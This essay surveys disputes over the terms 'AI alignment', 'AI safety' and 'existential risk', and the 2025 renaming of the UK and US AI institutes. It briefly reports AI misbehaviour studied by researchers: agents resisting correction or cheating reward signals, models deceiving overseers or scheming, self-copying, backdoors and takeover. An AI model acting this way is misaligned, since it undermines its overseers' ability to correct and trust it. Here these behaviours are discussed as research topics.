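The AI researcher David Krueger thought his colleagues were using "AI alignment" for three things: getting AI to do what people want, getting it to *try* to do what they want, and the whole effort to stop AI from causing human extinction. He wanted to keep the word for the second, Christiano's intent alignment. Getting AI to do what people want is the aim of nearly all AI research, and he suggested the best name for it might be "AI engineering". He preferred "AI existential safety" for the effort to prevent extinction.

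He gave four reasons for not equating intent alignment with existential safety:

1. *Small improvements may not make anyone safer.* The main effect of a moderate gain in alignment might be that many more people want to use AI.
2. *Even perfect alignment could end in disaster.* If everybody woke up tomorrow a million times more intelligent, Krueger wrote, the world might end by noon.
3. *Some ways of reducing the risk are not technical.* Governments and companies can regulate AI or agree on limits.
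4. *Some technical ways of reducing the risk are not alignment.* For example, researchers can develop methods of checking whether a system is trustworthy.

If the first two premises are true, intent alignment isn't enough for safety, and if the last two are true, it isn't the only thing that helps. It could still be necessary, so neither conclusion makes it unimportant.

The first premise is a conjecture, and Krueger offered no data for it. The history of GPT-3 fits it quite well, because the training that made the model more obedient also made it a product companies could sell to millions of people. But showing that the change increased the danger would require weighing the extra use against whatever safety the training added. The second premise requires only that something be possible, and the thought experiment is an example. Everyone in it is, in a sense, perfectly aligned with themselves,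 and they could still build terrible weapons or start a war. Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise.

The second and fourth premises depend on the narrow definition. In Yudkowsky's broader sense, an AI that led to the end of the world was not aligned, and alignment research includes methods of checking an AI. Krueger's argument therefore shows that people who use the narrow sense should not hope for as much from alignment as people who use the broad sense do, but it can't show that the broad sense is mistaken.

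### Wei Dai and Christiano on which sense came first

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, replied that the broad sense was the original one. He thought Christiano had caused most of the confusion, probably unintentionally, by giving an established term a narrower meaning. He said people should go back to the old definition, or use a different term where the risk of confusion was too great.

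Wei Dai had evidence from three sources. The first was Yudkowsky's page on Arbital. The second was *AI alignment topics*, a notice about research funding that was online by 2017, in which Christiano himself said that by "AI alignment" he meant building systems that "robustly advance human interests". The third, a 2017 post that linked to the notice, helped Wei Dai less because, as somebody pointed out, it described an AI with goals aligned with humanity's, which sounds more like the narrow sense.

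Christiano accepted that the Arbital page was older than his own use of the term, but he denied that the broad meaning had ever been clearly established. He argued that MIRI's 2014 agenda had called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, that its image of pointing an AI in a direction also suggested goals, and that virtually every problem people discussed under the name was also a problem of intent. He thought that, at most, some people had used the word more broadly.

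He considered the broad definition itself "extremely bad". Most people in AI believe their work helps AI produce good outcomes, so nearly all of them could say they work on alignment. The definition would cover ethicists who want AI's benefits distributed more fairly, engineers who improve an AI's predictions (if better predictions lead to better results), and someone who makes an AI better at politics so that it doesn't start a war by accident. People who adopt such a definition, he said, "cannot complain about linguistic drift when 'alignment' means anything at all".

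Wei Dai had given a partial answer in an earlier discussion of Christiano's definition. When Christiano asked whether making an AI better at prediction would count as alignment, Dai said it would for some especially important kinds of prediction. He would include only problems that AI makes much worse and problems best solved through AI design. This excludes some problems, but two people will agree on which ones only if they already agree about what AI makes worse.

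Wei Dai's strongest objection was that Christiano's definition moves some problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", which suggests that they are less urgent. An AI that sincerely wants to help could still give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgement can't keep up. It could also invent entertainments they can't resist, or persuade them with brilliant but wrong moral arguments. Wei Dai thought it crucial to prevent such outcomes, and he did not want to endorse Christiano's priorities every time he used the word "alignment". Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities, and said he should not have written that the excluded problems were much less urgent. He still wanted a name that would let people discuss those problems separately.

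The dates support Wei Dai against Christiano's 2018 definition, but they don't fully establish his conclusion. The oldest text, the 2014 agenda, fits neither side exactly, because it is about goals, as Christiano wanted, but requires them to be beneficial and not merely the operator's. Being first is also a poor reason to prefer a definition. Krueger told both of them that the history mattered less than having good terms in future. On the choice of future terms, Christiano's complaint is hard to answer, because a name that any AI researcher can claim doesn't help a funder who wants to support one kind of work.

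### Proposals to split the term

Bensinger, who had helped to spread the word in the first place, proposed accepting that "the alignment problem" was ambiguous and naming its senses:

- *Intent alignment* is getting an AI to try to do what it thinks the user wants.
- *"Strawberry problem" alignment* is getting an AI to carry out a few specific, very difficult tasks safely and reliably. The name comes from a test case in which an AI has to produce two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything weird or disruptive.
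- *CEV-style alignment* is getting an AI to work out fully how to make the future good. The initials stand for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

He admitted the last two could use better names. The strawberry sense also included a strategy, because the difficult tasks were supposed to end the period in which somebody's AI might destroy the world. One reader said this amounted to a superintelligent weapon. Bensinger answered that the tasks he had in mind would not involve physical force against anyone, and that he had come to prefer international agreements anyway.

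He saw an advantage in using "alignment" only for intent, since it would make clear that people could use a well-aligned machine to do bad things. But he worried that idealistic young researchers, as Yudkowsky had once been, would get the message that alignment research is for sober people who make AI useful to the powerful, and that anyone who wants AI to be good for the world should look elsewhere. This objection concerns recruitment rather than logic, but it deserves some weight because students choose a field partly by its name.

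*AI Alignment is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a post from 2023, proposed two replacement terms. "Aimability" means creating AI that does what its creator, owner or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" means choosing the goals that would lead to the best outcomes. According to the post, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. The two terms work well for the malicious operator, whose system has excellent aimability and terrible goalcraft. They are less helpful for the sincere assistant, because "aimability" doesn't distinguish a machine that misses its target because it has the wrong motives from one that is only incompetent.

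### What recent reviews found

*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* lists six different problems that people call "the Alignment Problem", including avoiding an AI takeover and making an AI's reasoning intelligible to humans. Jha and colleagues later reduced the variety to three ideals: Task Reliability, Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance. An AI fails Social Judiciousness if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society, and it fails Takeover Avoidance if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Christiano's definition doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The malicious operator's system fails Takeover Avoidance because it is optimising for undesirable effects, but Christiano would call it aligned.

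Jha and colleagues' main claim is that the three ideals compete. Training a model to make up fewer facts should please people who care about reliable answers or misinformation. People who fear an AI takeover may be less pleased, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world could be better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which can't both be true of the same object.

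The comparison goes too far, because two aims can both be achievable even if a piece of research helps with one and hinders the other. An AI that gives accurate answers, does society no harm and never tries to seize power may be very difficult to build, but it is logically possible. The paper also concedes that some methods, such as filtering a model's training data, may help with both Takeover Avoidance and Social Judiciousness while doing little harm to the abilities that matter for Task Reliability. It leaves open how often the aims conflict in practice, and suggests measuring whether work on false statements also improves a model's capacity for scheming.

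In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a class of problems. He borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. On his definition, misalignment arises whenever people specify the AI's objectives wrongly or one side has information that the other lacks. Bensinger had used the same framework in the email discussion, following Bostrom, and Christiano had understood his own definition as a version of it. But on LaCroix's definition, an AI that knows more than its user is enough to create the problem, whereas on Christiano's, a well-meaning AI is still aligned and its extra knowledge makes it a better assistant.

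Other academics have barely defined alignment. The literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) described value alignment as humans and AI agents "acting in ways that agree with each other", which would allow the humans to be the ones who adapt. When its reviewers recorded whether a paper defined the term, they also accepted meanings they could infer from the paper's proposed solution. If researchers get their definition from their method, they will find it easy to report that the method works. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* criticizes research on value alignment for rarely trying to say what values are.

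### Errors that overloading produces

The most dangerous mistake is to change definitions in the middle of an argument. For example, someone might say that a model is aligned because a company has trained it to follow instructions politely, and that experts say humanity will be safe from AI once it is aligned. The first statement is true in the fine-tuning sense and the second is true, almost by definition, in the outcome sense, so they don't show that this model, or better ones made in the same way, will be safe. An obedient AI makes the world safer only if the people it obeys want the right things and obedient systems do no harm in combination.

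*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes several related mistakes. People say a model is aligned when they mean it seems aligned, although finding out a model's real goals may be harder than training it. They treat alignment as something a model either has or lacks, when every existing model misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much alignment would be enough. They assume that methods that work on current tools, which wait for the next command, will also work on agents that act on their own initiative or on a superintelligence. They also forget to ask whose intentions an AI will follow. Competition may decide this, and AI systems could end up faithfully serving companies that care about profit, not people.

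According to the essay, all these errors make the situation look better than it is. Overloading can also mislead in other directions. Großmann warns against treating harm as proof of misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers eventually did severe damage to society, someone who judged only by results would have to call that AI misaligned, even though it had done exactly what people wanted at the time. Almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards, so he recommends setting the standard in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what a person could have known.

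The term is also ambiguous in law. The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" and calls for appropriate technical tools for evaluating models, but Jha and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish between the kinds of alignment an auditor might look for. Testing a model for demographic bias requires quite different methods from testing whether it can copy itself to other computers without help. An auditor could run either test and report the result as the model's alignment, even if the official who requested the audit wanted the other.

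## "AI safety" and "existential risk": dilution and the qualifiers meant to stop it

Krueger proposed the name "AI existential safety" for the effort to prevent human extinction, adding a qualifier to "AI safety", which many people in that effort already used. "AI safety" had come to mean at least two things. Some people use it to mean preventing catastrophe, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines. Others use it to mean preventing any harm from AI, including a self-driving car crash or a bank's unfair loan decision.

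Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that Wikipedia's article on AI safety contains both meanings. The article defines the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, think many researchers are similarly inconsistent. If asked for a definition, these researchers would mention harm in general, but in practice they treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

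The ambiguity makes some statistics hard to interpret. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of surveyed machine learning researchers thought their field should give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey. But the newer survey described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and warned that different definitions may explain the difference. The increase may therefore reflect either greater worry among researchers or a milder description of AI safety.

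### How the catastrophe-minded group lost its word

Krueger describes the dilution of "AI safety" in his post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He thinks people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 and broadened their subject to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, in order to make it legitimate. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. A researcher could work on such problems without an opinion about extinction.

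The plan partly succeeded, and its success diluted the term "AI safety". Krueger and Yarin Gal were the first two research directors at the UK's AI Safety Institute. Gal described his field as AI safety but did not accept the label "AI existential safety". By then, many people who cared mainly about extinction had moved to "alignment". In his 2021 PhD thesis, Krueger called "alignment" more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential safety. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. He believes "AI safety" is now a shorthand for existential safety again, although it still covers other concerns.

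This is one participant's account, and Krueger presents the motive as his own interpretation. His date also needs qualifying, because the 2012 LessWrong debate about renaming the Singularity Institute shows that people in this group already used the phrase and knew how broad it was. If they later chose it for its breadth, they have little reason to object that others understood it broadly.

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that people who work on AI bias, most of whom he considers scornful of extinction risk, deliberately broaden every term for work on preventing extinction in order to kill that work. Yudkowsky's better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to lend fairly are different problems, and people usually think more clearly about different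 problems if they have different names. Albergotti draws a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. He doubts that it could do this well if it were also responsible for workplace discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

Albergotti also reported a fear that the broad sense would make "AI safety" synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". A year later, governments began to drop "safety" from the names of their institutes.

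### The complaint from engineers and ethicists

Engineers had a meaning for "safety" long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines it as preventing a system from harming its environment, typically to protect lives, nature or property. Engineers start with requirements for what the system must do to satisfy the people who want it. They then look for hazards, conditions that could lead to harm even when the system meets those requirements. They estimate each hazard's likelihood and severity, and add functions to reduce the likelihood or the damage. An automated car, for example, has requirements for how it drives and a further safety requirement to limit the risk of collisions.

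On this account, alignment is a requirement, because a system must match somebody's intentions or values to be aligned. Khlaaf complains that by treating alignment as a safety measure, the AI community has allowed developers to "abdicate safety". They can show that a system does what people intended and then call it safe, even though the intended behavior may cause harm. For example, an employer might use AI to watch its workers every minute of the day. The AI could meet the requirement perfectly, but a safety engineer would still have to ask how the monitoring affects the workers.

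Khlaaf also thinks that evaluating the safety of a general-purpose model is intractable until somebody defines the conditions in which people will use it. An engineer might judge an automated car safe on certain roads in certain weather. A model that people use for almost anything has no such limits, so a company that calls it safe has not said what it is safe for. In her view, AI researchers borrowed a professional term and some of its techniques but neglected the distinctions that make those techniques work, which can give the public a false sense of safety.

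The ethicists' complaint is mostly about money and influence. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) observes that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce and was planning a summit on AI safety. Governments and companies were looking to a field with "safety" in its name for answers, but its technical agenda was too narrow to provide them. The paper calls instead for a "sociotechnical approach", which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

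Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, later told Albergotti that academic researchers first defined the problem of safe algorithms, that companies' trust and safety teams built on their work, and that this work always used a broad definition. On her account, Britain's AI Safety Institute was the one changing the term's meaning, by restricting it to technical questions about future advanced AI.

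American policy supports the broad sense of "AI safety". Wang explains in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems, and drew on conventional safety science. A year later, according to Chen's *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Vice President Kamala Harris asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities.

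Albergotti gives a different history, in which a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety" for most of the previous decade, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. Both accounts could be largely right, because they describe different things. Engineers have the oldest claim to the word "safety". Ethicists and trust and safety teams were protecting people from harmful algorithms, whatever they called the work. The group worried about catastrophe seems to have done the most to establish "AI safety" as the name of a field, though this history doesn't settle who should use the phrase now.

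### What 383 papers show

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed papers to find out what AI safety researchers work on. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two academic databases, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word about some stage in a system's life, such as design, training or removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept 383 papers, about one in seven. Each had to be mainly about AI, include a need for safe AI in its stated motivation, and offer something useful beyond one narrow application.

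They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for example when a classifier fails because its images are blurred or some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as agents modifying themselves, cheating their reward signals or resisting correction. This group includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk.

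Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological safety and that its popular association with extinction is misleading. They warn that this association may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false idea of the field, and lead people who don't believe the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

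The review is weaker evidence about the meaning of "AI safety" than it appears. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noise and outliers, because robustness to noise is a standard topic in machine learning. The reviewers also decided for themselves which papers had a safety motivation, so the sample partly reflects their own broad idea of safety. They don't report how many of the 383 papers call their subject "AI safety". The databases also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about catastrophe do much of their writing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps and their search's cutoff date of 1 November 2023. The review still shows that there is a large peer-reviewed literature on preventing AI failures that has little to do with extinction.

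Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition of AI safety. They say people should choose the definition that best explains what typical AI safety projects have in common and best helps to reduce harm. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would seek power and an engineer who builds a detector for unusual inputs share little except the aim of preventing harm from AI. A definition that required the methods of safety engineering would exclude the philosopher. Research on bias would be pushed to the margins if the definition limited the field to catastrophic risks, and its researchers might then lose funding and invitations to advise governments.

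Their definition excludes some things, including research on whether a powerful system has legitimate authority, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI could help people flourish. But it includes any project *aimed* at preventing or reducing harm, and an engineer who makes a medical AI more accurate could easily claim that aim. Christiano made a similar complaint about the broad sense of "alignment". The claim that a broad definition would reduce harm also depends on how funders and officials respond, and they might spread their attention too thinly. The argument is more convincing about who should be consulted, but a government can consult experts on both bias and extinction without treating the two topics as one field.

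### What "existential risk" covers

The obvious way to narrow "safety" was to add "existential", but that word had problems too. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, defining it as a risk where an adverse outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition includes outcomes in which people survive. If a dictator used AI to take over the world and prevented all further progress forever, that would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived fairly comfortable lives. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if civilisation eventually recovered.

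Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Only bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, humanity survives in some form but can never develop into anything greater. In a shriek, it develops, but only into a very limited version of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value. To recognise any of the last three, you need an opinion about what humanity could and should become. Someone who thinks a simple farming life would be good enough forever might not see a crunch as a catastrophe.

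In everyday English, "existential" has a much looser meaning. A company can face an existential threat from a competitor, and a teenager can have an existential crisis. In a 2023 *Scientific American* article titled "AI is an existential threat—just not the way you think", the philosopher Nir Eisikovits worried that AI would wear away abilities that people consider essential to being human. Wei Dai complained instead that the term covers problems that aren't literally existential, because humanity survives them.

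In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses. Accumulative risks fit Bostrom's definition, since the result would be just as permanent. If she is right, researchers who study misinformation or the concentration of economic power may also be working on existential risk, and "existential" no longer separates the two groups that claim "AI safety".

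The Center for AI Safety avoided these problems in its one-sentence statement of May 2023, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It probably chose "extinction" because hundreds of signatories and millions of readers would understand the word without a definition. The *New York Times* put "Risk of Extinction" in its headline, so the claim reached the public unchanged. But people who expected a permanent loss of control rather than death had to sign a statement about an outcome they thought less likely.

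### Names with a qualifier

"AI existential safety" has been in use since about 2020. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives that year for ARCHES (*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*), a report by the researcher Andrew Critch and Krueger. According to Krueger, people popularised "existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Yarin Gal accepted one label and not the other, which suggests that the longer name did separate the two groups. Bensinger, quoted in *Don't call it AI alignment*, was content to use "AGI existential safety" until someone found a better term.

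A qualifier doesn't help when people leave it out. In the discussion of Krueger's analysis of "alignment", one reader complained that "AI existential safety" easily becomes "AI safety", which listeners take to mean self-driving cars. The word "existential" can also mislead, because people define existential risk differently. Krueger explains it as the risk that AI will destroy the world, "or specifically, cause human extinction", which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. Two people could therefore both work on AI existential safety and disagree about whether it covers a comfortable, permanent dictatorship.

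"X-safety" is short enough that nobody needs to abbreviate it. But the "x" means nothing to a newcomer, so the term works best among people who already know the definition. Its obscurity protects it from dilution, as with any jargon, but also makes it a poor choice for a newspaper or a law. An economist who teaches the subject to undergraduates preferred plain "AI safety" because students new to the issues find it far clearer.

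"AGI safety" specifies the kind of AI but not the size of the harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read it as a signal that the speaker means catastrophe. They cite the researchers Richard Ngo, who introduced "AGI safety" by describing machines that could take control from humans, and Samuel Bowman, who used the term interchangeably with "AI safety". But taken literally, the term would include a small accident involving an AGI and exclude a catastrophe involving a simpler system, even one that helped terrorists design a virus. Its meaning also depends on the definition of "AGI", which is disputed.

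Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to all of these names, because they oppose every attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk from AI. A qualifier can show which problem someone works on, but not how much money and attention that problem deserves.

Another reader in the Krueger discussion thought a word for catastrophic risk would become mainstream without losing its meaning only if the ideas behind it became mainstream too. Until then, they expected any such word to be either diluted or obscure. They worried that even "catastrophic risk" could come to mean a risk of dozens of deaths instead of millions.

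### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

The most extreme response was a name that nobody else would want. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay critical of the movement, credits Yudkowsky with coining "AI notkilleveryoneism" after outsiders had taken up both "AI safety" and "AI alignment". Christiano called it a recent and amusing proposal, and was sympathetic to using it for one part of the field, the effort to stop AI from deliberately killing everyone. The term was in use by 21 March 2023, when a post on the website of MIRI (2023) referred to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The bracketed word suggests that readers still needed "alignment" to understand the new term.

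"Notkilleveryoneism" is hard to dilute because it is so ugly that hardly anyone gains by borrowing it. Companies, officials and researchers all benefit from an association with "safety", but using "notkilleveryoneism" in a grant application about fair lending would not improve it. The word's meaning is also clear from its parts, so a newcomer can judge whether a project belongs by asking whether it would help keep everyone alive. The word would be hard to apply to a biased hiring program, or to use as loosely as businesses use "existential".

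The word "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to take seriously. The Alignment Forum lists a post titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb", and a government seems unlikely to use the word in the name of an institute. This is a major disadvantage for people whose warnings already sound like science fiction to many listeners.

The word "notkilleveryoneism" is also narrower than the concerns of many people it is supposed to describe. One critic thought that an AI takeover would probably not kill everyone, though it might well kill a billion people. He compared the name to saying that you work on stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everyone in the United States, when your real worry is what he might do with more power. The name also leaves out anything worse than the death of all humans. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), a short blog post, suggests that the stakes might be that high, though its writer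 still found this weird to say in public.

One advantage of this narrowness is that it requires less philosophical agreement. *Response to nostalgebraist* argues that the case for notkilleveryoneism is not about longtermism, the view that what happens in the distant future matters enormously, and that this is fine. People can object to being murdered without a theory about humanity's potential. "Existential risk" includes more of what Bostrom cared about, but it requires listeners to accept more of his philosophy.

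The new name did not catch on. *The Failed Strategy* says the movement's members now have no agreed name for themselves, and that the only one outsiders widely understand is "AI doomers", which their opponents coined and many of them find offensive. One critic said that whichever name he used, he would be told either that "AI safety" now meant other people or that "doomers" was rude. He chose "doomers" but offered to switch if the movement agreed on something better.

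### Is an AI safe if someone uses it for mass murder?

These qualifiers all concern which harms count, but most leave open whether deliberate harm does. One researcher who uses "AGI safety" for his own work defines it so that if an evil person wants to kill everyone and successfully uses an AGI to do so, that still counts as a success for AGI safety. He admitted that this sounds odd, but compared it to "nuclear weapons safety", which does not include preventing a deliberate, authorised launch.

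The comparison shows that the usage has a precedent. It also has a practical reason, since preventing a bomb from exploding by accident takes different skills from preventing a war. The phrase misleads nobody when applied to nuclear weapons, because everyone knows that a safe one is still a weapon. But a customer or minister told that an AI is safe may well assume that it won't help a murderer.

Khlaaf's definition gives the opposite answer, because it counts harm from a system doing what people intended. So does Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, which covers every harm from developing and deploying AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* emphasises unintended behaviour, which is closer to the nuclear usage. This disagreement is separate from the one about catastrophe, since someone concerned only with extinction could include or exclude intentional harm, and so could someone concerned mainly with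 cars.

Definitions based only on extinction have a different problem. In another online discussion, someone imagined an AGI that was certain never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year. By a strict existential standard it would be safe, but people who had been told so would be right to feel misled. "AI existential safety" is a better term than "AI safety" in this case because it makes clear that smaller disasters are outside its scope. To address the example of the murderer as well, a speaker also has to say whether the promise of safety covers accidents, deliberate misuse or both.

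## Why government institutes dropped "safety" from their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and study their dangers. By the end of 2025, both institutes and the international network they belonged to had dropped "safety" from their names.

### Britain chooses "security"

The British institute had changed its name before. It started as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. As the AI Safety Institute, it was responsible for evaluating four kinds of risk: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised work on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the unlikely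 but extreme possibility of humanity completely losing control of AI. This was the broad sense of "AI safety", a term whose scope researchers were still disputing.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name, "AI Security Institute", on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a meeting about defence and foreign policy. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

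Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave another reason in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He didn't say how he knew what the public expected. His own department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that people adopt AI safely and responsibly.

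He did not explain what the institute had been doing about freedom of speech. The 2023 launch had mentioned misinformation but not freedom of speech, so he may have meant research on misinformation, which opponents often call censorship.

The exclusion of bias drew the most criticism. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that the public might turn against AI if governments did nothing about such risks. He also said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to deal with them. Kyle later answered this in part in a letter that mentioned a funding scheme for fairness research, but such a scheme does not replace a team that tests models. Andrew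 Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development".

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, suspected that Britain was following President Trump. In the same week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. US Vice President JD Vance had told the delegates he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The timing fits Meyer's explanation, but the British government never gave it as a reason.

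### The United States chooses "standards and innovation"

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the institute's original task as developing standards for the transparency, robustness and reliability of AI models. The institute also aimed to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and form a consortium of interested parties.

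On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. The complaint was odd because the institute's agreements with AI companies were voluntary. It was also odd that he immediately went on to promise to keep AI systems secure by "our national security standards".

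Lutnick limited the centre's scope by describing what it would look for, whereas the British government had listed forbidden subjects. The centre would concentrate its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and search the adversaries' systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave. Abroad, it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Most of the testing would have suited an institute with "Safety" in its name, but opposing regulation would have fitted that name poorly.

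Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that "language is never neutral" in the governance of AI, and that the new name marked a change of vision. The old vision emphasised reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public, while the new one put innovation, speed and global competitiveness above everything else.

Other observers saw less of a break. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the centre's main role was "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models and be the industry's main contact in government. In *Commerce transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that favours AI regulation, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the attention to security vulnerabilities and to risks from both domestic and foreign models. He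 thought the hard part would be getting the centre enough resources and authority.

### The international network and the summits

The institutes had been cooperating through a network of nine countries and the European Union. At its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four priorities: research on risks, joint testing, guidance on interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Its members said they wanted to "minimize harm" from advanced AI.

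In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with AI. The announcement did not exclude any subject, but a newcomer could no longer tell from the name that the members measure AI because it might be dangerous.

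Several members evidently had no objection to the word "safety". *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the AI Security Institute's report on the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, mentions AI Safety Institutes in Singapore and Canada. Australia has one too, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, a release from the British technology department (DSIT). The members probably wanted a name that governments on either side of the argument over "safety" could accept, although none seems to have said so.

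Britain and Canada have since switched from "safety" to "security" in describing the same partnership. They formed it in 2024 as the "Science of AI Safety Partnership". The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes its renewal as a partnership on "AI security", though one of the two institutes involved still has "Safety" in its name. The partners plan to share information on the risks of the most advanced models, coordinate evaluations and perhaps exchange staff.

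The titles of the international AI summits changed in a similar way, and they began to change earlier:

| Date | Place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit |

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* listed misuse and loss of control as the first summit's two main subjects. The Seoul summit's title names only a city, although governments still issued a statement there on "AI safety science". The words "Action" and "Impact" in later summit titles don't mention any danger. LessWrong readers had disliked "impacts" for being vague, but that vagueness presumably helps a host who wants both enthusiasts and worriers to attend.

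### Two differences between safety and security

People who contrast "safety" with "security" may have either of two differences in mind.

The first is about causes. Safety engineers mostly protect people from accidents, and security engineers protect them from adversaries. The difference affects how much a small weakness matters. Suppose a chatbot is supposed to refuse dangerous requests but answers one in 10,000 of them, at random. If 300 people ask such questions out of curiosity, there is only about a 3% chance that any of them gets an answer. An attacker who sends 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one, since 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 is about 0.63. A real attacker would also learn from the refusals and do better.

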